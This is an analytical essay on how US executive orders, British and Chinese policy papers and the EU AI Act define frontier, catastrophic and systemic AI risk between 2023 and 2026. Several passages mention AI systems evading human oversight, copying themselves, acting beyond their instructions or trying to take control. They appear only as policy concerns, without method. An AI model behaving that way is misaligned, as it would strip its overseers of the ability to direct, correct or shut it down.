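On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their frontier models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This applies the principle of Biden's definition. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first. That fairly describes the mood in the White House, but the Action Plan had recommended such tests ten months earlier, and the old Safety Institute had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

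The White House then prepared an executive order on reviewing models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". The draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that industry figures had objected, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a ceremony. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that this version cut the review period to 30 days.

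The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409, 2026), does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "safety". "Risk" occurs once, in "insider-risk", which refers to people who might steal or leak a company's model. Biden's order listed harms, while Trump's refers to "new national security considerations".

Its term for the models is "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests that measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though Biden's definition would have included it. Because the threshold is secret, a company cannot apply the definition itself, but it can ask the government whether a model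 it is developing qualifies.

If the model qualifies, the order lets the company give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early. Public release would normally come after that, although Taft describes the 30 days as a review before public release. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or permit for new models.

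| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "dual-use foundation model" | "covered frontier model" |
| Dangers in the definition | weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | cyber capabilities |
| Who qualifies | published definition, with a computing threshold in the interim | NSA director decides, using classified tests |
| What companies provide | reports, including test results | access to the model itself |
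| Legal force for companies | compulsory | voluntary |

Under Biden's reporting rules, companies described their own tests to officials. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because companies that join its scheme let officials run tests themselves.

The rest of Order 14409 is about defending computer systems. It creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the repair of software flaws, and it seeks to get AI security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI.

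*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. This is slightly overstated, since CAISI's agreements came four weeks earlier, but the order did give the work to stronger institutions, while also making it harder to see. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August and had no plans to publish it. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), writing that the government's way of reviewing frontier systems "must be public". Outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a model has to be before Trump's definition applies, whereas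 they could read and debate Biden's.

### "Super intelligence" and the statements of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies are to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The change applies to websites, reports and policy documents but does not alter existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

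"Superintelligence" was already central to arguments about human extinction. It typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and people who fear extinction from AI mostly have such a system in mind. Under the order, "super intelligence" also covers an agency's spam filter. The term has become prominent in official texts while losing much of its meaning. On 6 December, about a week after the deadline for the definition, Giella found that the word was still causing confusion and that some agencies still wrote "AI".

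Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord, which nobody can enforce, on the same day as the renaming order. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) counts six companies and describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports four layers of controls and audits for the safety of frontier models, and says the signers left open putting them into law later.

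The accord is the closest thing in Trump's second term to the commitments of July 2023. The 2023 commitments listed dangers to test for, such as biological weapons and self-replication, while press accounts of the accord focus on who inside a company does the checking. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

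On 4 October, after that meeting with the companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump wanted it to protect American lives and to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States leads in AI. His social media post announcing it did not specify its powers or who would oversee it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the way the administration has classified AI risk since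 the Action Plan.

Trump took no consistent position on AI risk that autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. On 4 December he praised the new name for the technology but said it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care, according to Giella's report.

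Unlike the word "hoax", the later remarks acknowledge that there is something to manage. They are still far weaker than the 21 September appeal in which twenty other national leaders demanded mandatory testing, and none of the remarks changed what companies have to do.

### What survived under the security label

PPC Land makes the most direct case for continuity, calling the logic of Trump's June order "structurally identical" to that of Biden's because both presidents thought the government should be able to examine powerful models before their public release. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously finds that certain tasks in the two orders are similar and that Trump's treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools. On the continuity view, the Trump administration dropped vocabulary it associated with its opponents, then rebuilt much of the policy as security policy,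 with a renamed institute running much the same tests.

There is good evidence that US policy on AI misuse carried over from Biden to Trump. Testing of AI models for help with weapons and hacking continued under both presidents, as did the policy of screening orders for synthetic DNA. The "national security" label also dates from Biden, whose memorandum had already made frontier models part of national security policy.

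Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, saw the White House, OpenAI and Congress converging on "a narrow vision of AI regulation" focused on national security and the safety of frontier models, in remarks carried by Puresource News. She is right that the scope shrank when compared with the whole of Order 14110, which also had sections on workers, civil rights and consumers. But the part she saw surviving is the part about very large harms, so her complaint is partly evidence that this concern outlasted the others.

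Biden's and Trump's documents differ in which large harms they cover. Biden's definition covered weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Trump's June order covers cyberattacks, and CAISI's work and the Action Plan still cover biological and chemical weapons. But little in Trump's documents addresses the evasion of human control, apart from the Action Plan's recommendation to fund research on controlling AI systems. A security agency is well suited to assessing how an enemy could use a model, but is less likely to consider what the model might do on its own.

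Developers' duties changed more than the subject matter did. In 2024, developers had to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. None of Trump's orders requires developers to report anything, and the June scheme is voluntary. Compulsory reporting on frontier models now depends mainly on state laws such as SB 53, and Trump has asked for a federal statute that would override state laws on AI.

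## British and Chinese policy documents

Neither Britain nor China has a statute that defines catastrophic risk from AI, so language about such risk appears mostly in policy papers, ministers' statements, technical guidance and, in China, a Communist Party journal. Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley, and then promised a law on the most powerful models. China already had binding rules on generative AI at the time of the summit, but its regulators had written them mainly to govern content.

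### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

In October 2023 Britain's technology department published a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*. It defined frontier AI much as the Bletchley Declaration did, and sorted the risks into societal harms (such as bias and job losses), misuse, and loss of control. Under loss of control, it discussed the possibility that future systems would actively reduce human control. Negotiators were cutting that idea from the draft declaration in the same weeks.

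The AI Safety Institute's founding paper followed in November and set the aim of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, and effects on society, including biased outputs. It could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The change narrowed the institute's subject by leaving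 out bias and freedom of speech, but widened it to include crimes such as fraud, which would rarely count as catastrophic under California's law.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Weapons and hacking had always been priorities, but the founding paper had also included bias. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he added that the risks might come not only from people misusing models but "from the models themselves", a source of risk missing from the press release's list of examples.

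Critics thought the change went deeper. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated the partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was moving toward using frontier AI in defense and national security. But the government said the laboratory would help assess the risks of frontier AI, which is different from deploying it. There is stronger evidence for a change of subject on bias than on military use.

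The AI Security Institute continued its testing. Liz Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that the institute had tested over 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. According to the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Tarassenko also said that no other government body outside the United States had received for safety testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without using the word "safety" or "security".

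### The frontier AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, was more cautious. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers (quoted in Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). No bill followed, and the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not promise one (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

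In the June debate, Lord Clement-Jones called this a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation". When another peer pressed Lloyd for the reason, she answered that AI has a wide range of uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, so the government prefers to regulate most AI "at the point of use". Her answer explained the current policy but not why the government had changed its mind. Regulating at the point of use works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, but badly for the risks that the 2023 papers were about, because a model can acquire the ability to help make a weapon, or to evade its developer, before any hospital or bank has used it. Lord Watson made much the same objection, citing Mythos.

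The Bishop of Hereford and the astronomer Lord Rees also used the word "catastrophic" in that debate. Lloyd spoke of "potentially harmful capabilities".

Ministers used stronger language that autumn. Asked about regulation, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 12 October he told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He added that the state could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever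 necessary". He also spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence", two weeks after Trump had ordered American agencies to adopt that term.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) has the most specific wording of the day. It says the government might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from dangers including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Officials would also look at how organizations could report near misses. Loss of control had moved from a discussion paper into plans for a bill, although the bill mainly concerns the security of essential services.

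A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to come. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The two accounts are compatible, since a clause with a narrow stated purpose can confer a wide power. The scope of that power in practice would depend largely on the secondary legislation.

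In November a House of Commons committee concluded that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The institute also has no legal right to see a model before release, and nobody has the power to stop a deployment when the institute's findings differ from the company's.

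On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*). In his view, passing a law would not make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Constantin also reports that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

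This is a serious argument, because most leading developers are abroad and can decide which governments to help. It also means that the success of voluntary testing has become a reason not to make testing compulsory. The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, because companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, said Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right that it has the legal power. It is harder to predict whether the companies would accept the terms or leave the market, and Reynolds offered no evidence that they would leave.

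The claim that Britain gave up the word "safety" while continuing to test for severe risks is true of the institute, except for its work on bias, but less true of the government as a whole. By late 2026 ministers were writing more explicitly about loss of control than when they renamed the institute, and they still had not introduced the law Labour had promised before the renaming.

### What Chinese documents mean by "safety"

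The British renaming from "safety" to "security" does not translate neatly into Chinese, because 安全 (*ānquán*) means both. The English word depends on the translator, so "AI security" in one translated Chinese document and "AI safety" in another do not necessarily differ in meaning. The Chinese term for "loss of control", 失控 (*shīkòng*), is less ambiguous.

The legal rank of the documents varies much more than their subject matter.

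| Document | Rank | Characteristic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | binding regulation | 安全评估, "security assessment" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | non-binding guidance | 失控, "loss of control", as a future risk |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | directs officials, not developers | 人工智能安全, "AI safety" or "AI security" |
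| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | non-binding guidance | 防范失控, "prevent loss of control" |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | statute | 风险监测评估, "risk monitoring and assessment" |
| Planning agency's announcement, 3 November 2026 | statement of plans | safety standards for the whole life cycle |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | party-journal essay, no legal force | a possible threat to human survival |

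The standards committee TC260 released the first framework on 9 September 2024. It supplied its own English translation, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), so "safety" in the title was the committee's choice. The framework already included the possibility that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, but treated it as a distant danger among many nearer ones. TC260 is a technical body, but its guidance matters because China's internet regulator backs it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the regulator as orchestrating the first release and using the yearly updates to maintain its influence.

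A year later, the second version of the framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. They described the framework as showing how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. That makes it good evidence of expert opinion near the regulator, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe.

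### Emergency planning and the rules that bind

Chinese leaders' own statements are mostly about preparedness. The February 2025 emergency plan lists AI with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". In April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The paper defines these as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, a level it finds consistent with both China's top disaster tier and SB 53.

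That may be right, but the plan's wording does not establish it, because the same list includes network data security, where incidents range from trivial to grave. TC260's emergency guidelines, finalized in September 2025, also cover more than catastrophes. They use ten categories of incident from an existing standard and four levels of severity, and they include incidents such as model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks. A company following them would prepare for lesser incidents far more often than for a disaster.

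"Controllable" is ambiguous too. It can mean that an AI system does not escape its operators, or that it does not produce text the Party objects to. The binding rules are much clearer about the second meaning. Under the Interim Measures, providers of models that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register them and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values". A recommended national standard of April 2025 sets out tests for these aims across 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and content safety.

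The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these, and its new language covers monitoring, assessing and overseeing AI risks in general. Zhang and colleagues concede that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk. Although they have an interest in promoting that proposal, their concession weakens their more hopeful reading of the emergency plan. Chinese developers already had to undergo a government review before release, a requirement Reynolds refused to impose in Britain, but the review was not designed to address the dangers in the frameworks.

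Researchers outside the regulators have gone further. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can mean restrictions on developing or releasing the model. In November a government-affiliated institute reported that it had tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often "non-professionals" succeeded in producing complete attack code, a worry similar to the one about non-experts in Biden's executive order.

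### The texts of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The agency can announce and help carry out a plan, but only the national legislature can pass a statute.

That month, *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with far stronger language. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as calling it the strongest language on existential risk in such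 an authoritative outlet. The essay gives regulators no new powers, but the journal's standing makes it a useful signal of what officials may now say in public.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report from that month, also uses the word "existential". A group led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) defined "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" in the report as widespread, hard to reverse and possibly threatening to humanity's long-term survival. The group considered the conditions that might trigger these risks not well enough understood, and it ranked misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. Chinese institutions and companies took part, but the report states that it does not represent any government's position.

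Language about extreme risk clearly increased in Chinese policy documents between 2024 and 2026, but the strongest wording is in the texts with the least legal force, and the binding rules have changed much less. Competition with the United States evidently did not stop Chinese officials from discussing loss of control, though these documents contain little evidence that it prompted them to. TC260 made "prevent loss of control" a principle two months after the White House had declared an AI race, but it had described the same danger in 2024, and American limits on chip exports to China were older still. The experts who advise Chinese officials had also been asking for emergency preparations since at least September 2024.

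## How "systemic risk" entered the EU AI Act and what it came to mean

The European Union, unlike Britain and China, has a statute that defines a category of large-scale AI risk. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI models apply to providers of models "with systemic risk". Negotiators created that category in the last weeks of 2023, when they borrowed the phrase from banking and platform regulation and gave it a new meaning.

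### From the Council's first text to the December deal

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It classed software that screened job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. A company that only supplied a trained model to other firms merely had to cooperate with them.

This worked badly for models with no particular use, and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, kept changing its approach to them. Kutterer (2024) traces these changes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. In late 2021 the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council, left general-purpose AI out. The next year the French government extended some of the high-risk duties to it, and under Czech chairmanship the Council kept that approach but left the details for later. The Council's text covered only high-risk uses, so a provider could avoid regulation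 by forbidding those uses in its terms. Governments adopted this position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Parliament was slower, so it had six months to react to ChatGPT. Article 28b of its June 2023 text would have regulated foundation models directly, whatever their eventual use. Providers would have had to look for harm their models might do to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to reduce these risks and document any they could not remove. The article did not single out the most powerful models.

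In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules of this kind and favored codes of conduct for model developers. Agence Europe attributed their resistance to a wish to protect national champions. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had to find a text that both the three governments and Parliament could accept.

The 28 November proposal in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) adopted Parliament's idea of regulating the models themselves but promised "only very limited obligations". Extra duties would apply only to models with systemic risk, and companies could comply by following codes of practice. The codes look like a concession to the three governments, although the Commission would have to approve them and the underlying duties would be binding.

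A revised text, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, followed on 6 December, and the negotiators reached a political agreement two days later. Germany and France still hesitated. According to Agence Europe, Germany agreed to support the law on 30 January 2024, when a party in its governing coalition dropped its objections, and France followed after obtaining regular updates of the threshold above which a model may pose systemic risk. Parliament approved the law on 13 March, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records.

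### Three versions of the definition

The wording of the definition changed twice in that time.

| Element | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "systemic risk at Union level" | "systemic risk at Union level" | "systemic risk" |
| Source | "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models | the same | the same |
| Economic effect | "serious negative impact on products, capital and services" | "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" | "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" |
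| Link to other harms | "and" | "and with" | "or due to" |
| Other harms | to society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | the same as in December |
| Spread | not mentioned | "propagated at scale across the value chain" | the same as in December |

Between November and December, the negotiators added fundamental rights, which had been in Parliament's article. They also replaced "national security" with "public security", perhaps because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

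In the November text, the phrase about reach was in the rule for classifying models. A model could qualify solely because its reach gave it a large effect on the market, which the text presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the Union had access to it. In December the negotiators removed this criterion from the rule and put nearly the same phrase into the definition of systemic risk. To meet the new definition, a risk needed both a market impact due to reach and negative effects on health, safety, rights or society.

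The final text changed "and with" to "or due to", which widens the definition. Suppose only a few dozen laboratories use a model, but it could help one of them release a dangerous virus. Under the December wording, a provider could argue that such a little-used model had no market impact "due to its reach". The final wording allows the foreseeable effect on public health to establish market impact by itself.

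The definition still requires a significant impact on the Union market in every case. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this requirement fits badly with harms such as discrimination, whose effect on markets may be slight or hard to trace. They suspect that it comes from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonize its internal market, but point out that the Digital Services Act has the same basis and no such requirement. They would read "Union market" broadly, as a market that is shaped by law and includes respect for fundamental rights. The definition could then cover harms such as discrimination, but the market requirement would exclude little.

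### The older meanings in banking and platform law

In banking, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through a connected system. When a bank cannot pay its debts, its lenders run short of cash and sell assets, which lowers prices and weakens other banks that hold the same assets. Depositors may then withdraw their savings from banks that had been sound. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea through research on the bank runs of the 1930s and into European policy from 1990. After the 2008 financial crisis, a 2010 EU regulation defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy.

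The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses the term differently. It does not define systemic risk, but lists four groups of risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

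These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A harmful design choice is systemic because one service exposes so many people to it, even if it doesn't set off a chain of company failures.

The AI Act took more from platform law than from banking law. Its list of harms resembles the one in the Digital Services Act, and Kutterer notes that the two laws share a two-level structure, with general duties for all providers and heavier ones for a few. The AI Act also borrowed a way for companies to contest their classification from the Digital Markets Act, a law on dominant platforms.

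The main idea the AI Act inherits from banking is that harm spreads. Bank failures spread between institutions that depend on one another, whereas in the Act harm spreads down the "value chain", from a model to the products that other companies build on it. This is much closer to what worried Bommasani and colleagues in 2021, that a flaw in one foundation model would pass to everything adapted from it. The Act's closest parallel to a bank panic is in Recital 110, which explains the definition and mentions an event setting off a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city.

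Unlike financial and platform regulation, the AI Act requires systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models. A small bank can start a panic, and an old platform stays under the Digital Services Act as long as it has enough users. Hacker and colleagues argue that tying systemic risk to the abilities of single models contradicts decades of research on how the parts of a system interact. If many investment firms used similar models of modest ability, for example, the models might all recommend selling at once and cause a crash. A banking regulator would call this systemic risk, but it may fall outside the AI Act's definition because no advanced capability is involved.

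Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes a second departure from the financial meaning of "systemic risk". Financial regulators worry about failures that begin inside a network of institutions, while most of the risks in the AI Act concern a model's effects on society, such as weaker democratic processes. He concludes that the term has become a stand-in for uncertainty about what the models might do.

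The drafting record supports him. The November 2023 text said that a model with high-impact capabilities might raise systemic risks because its outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it, but this explanation disappeared from the definitions a week later. The uncertainty is also a fair reason to regulate, as Anderljung and colleagues had argued. Banking law could wait for well-documented systemic failures, but an AI law that did so would have had nothing to cover in 2023.

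### Classification by capability

Article 51 determines which models the category includes, mainly by their capabilities. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. (The Bletchley Declaration had used the same three words to define the frontier a few weeks before they appeared in the Council's text.) The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds a certain amount. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering other factors such as its number of users.

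Once a model is in the category, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines. The Act therefore uses a model's capabilities to decide whether its provider has this duty, but a separate provision defines the risks in terms of harm. Recital 111 connects the two with the assertion that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Under the same recital, a model can also qualify through its reach alone, a route that negotiators had removed from the article itself in December 2023.

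Kutterer calls the definitions "tautologically structured". A risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model with high-impact capabilities counts as one with systemic risk, so nobody has to find an actual danger. Hacker and colleagues raise the same objection. They argue that Article 51 must require a systemic risk as well as high capability, because a model might be among the most advanced and still pose no systemic risk if its safeguards are nearly perfect.

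The text of Article 51 contradicts them, because a model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets *any* of the listed conditions. But the Act lets a provider show that, in exceptional cases, its model presents no systemic risks despite its capabilities. In practice, capability creates a presumption of risk that the provider has to disprove. Safeguards alone would probably not be enough, since Recital 110 lists the possibility of removing them as a factor that influences systemic risk. Biden's 2023 executive order similarly defined dual-use foundation models without regard to safeguards.

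The word "specific" is harder to interpret. If it means that a risk must be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies. Kutterer reviewed the dozen or so risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 and found that most had already appeared in smaller models. If "specific" means only that advanced models have the capability behind the risk, nearly everything qualifies, including bias in ordinary generated text.

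Hacker and colleagues settle reluctantly on a reading between these two, in which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. A new model that helps much more with a biological weapon than older models did would meet this test, even if the older ones gave some help. This reading fits Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with capability, and it is probably the best available. But it awkwardly excludes the harm from fake sexual images of real people, however many people they hurt, because older image generators can produce them as well as the newest ones can.

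Hacker and colleagues suggest that the Act define systemic risk by the harm and separately state that only certain providers have duties, because small companies cannot bear the cost or because regulators need a clear cutoff. This would change few companies' obligations at first, but the law would no longer imply that less advanced models cannot cause large-scale harm.

### Recital 110 and its debt to Bletchley

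Recital 110 names particular dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, that the definition does not. The December 2023 compromise already contained a full draft of the recital. It opens with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, starting with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

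Those last words come from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had published five weeks earlier. They were a mild replacement for a warning about systems seeking influence. The recital omits the declaration's word "catastrophic" but adds details that the declaration lacked, including lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same list includes discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy.

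Recital 110 gives a long list of risks without ranking them. The Code of Practice had to specify which risks a company must always examine.

### How the Code of Practice chose four risks

The Code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission's AI Office after consulting hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society. Some of these experts had helped to shape the vocabulary of 2021 and 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement on extinction, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on governance, and Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024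 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks and added that companies "may identify" others. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the six to four, and the final list kept those four.

| Risk | November 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | named | named | named |
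| Cyber offense | named | named | named |
| Loss of control | named | named | named |
| Manipulation | named, with large-scale disinformation | named as "harmful manipulation" | named as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | named | part of loss of control | part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | named | for "potential consideration" | an example to draw on |
| Privacy, the environment, major accidents | examples of further risks | for "potential consideration" | examples to draw on |

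*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the four risks. Loss of control means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second draft had called this "loss of human oversight", but the drafters went back to "loss of control" because respondents found it clearer. The weapons and cyber risks include making attacks much easier for malicious people or much more damaging. Harmful manipulation involves distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, for instance through personalized deception.

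The four risks closely resemble the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed in *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. Biden's order and California's SB 53 both left out disinformation, but the European list keeps it in the form of manipulation. One vice-chair cannot have decided this alone, and Recital 110 already pointed to all four risks. But the list shows how much of the 2023 research agenda survived in a document written while the EU was turning toward competitiveness.

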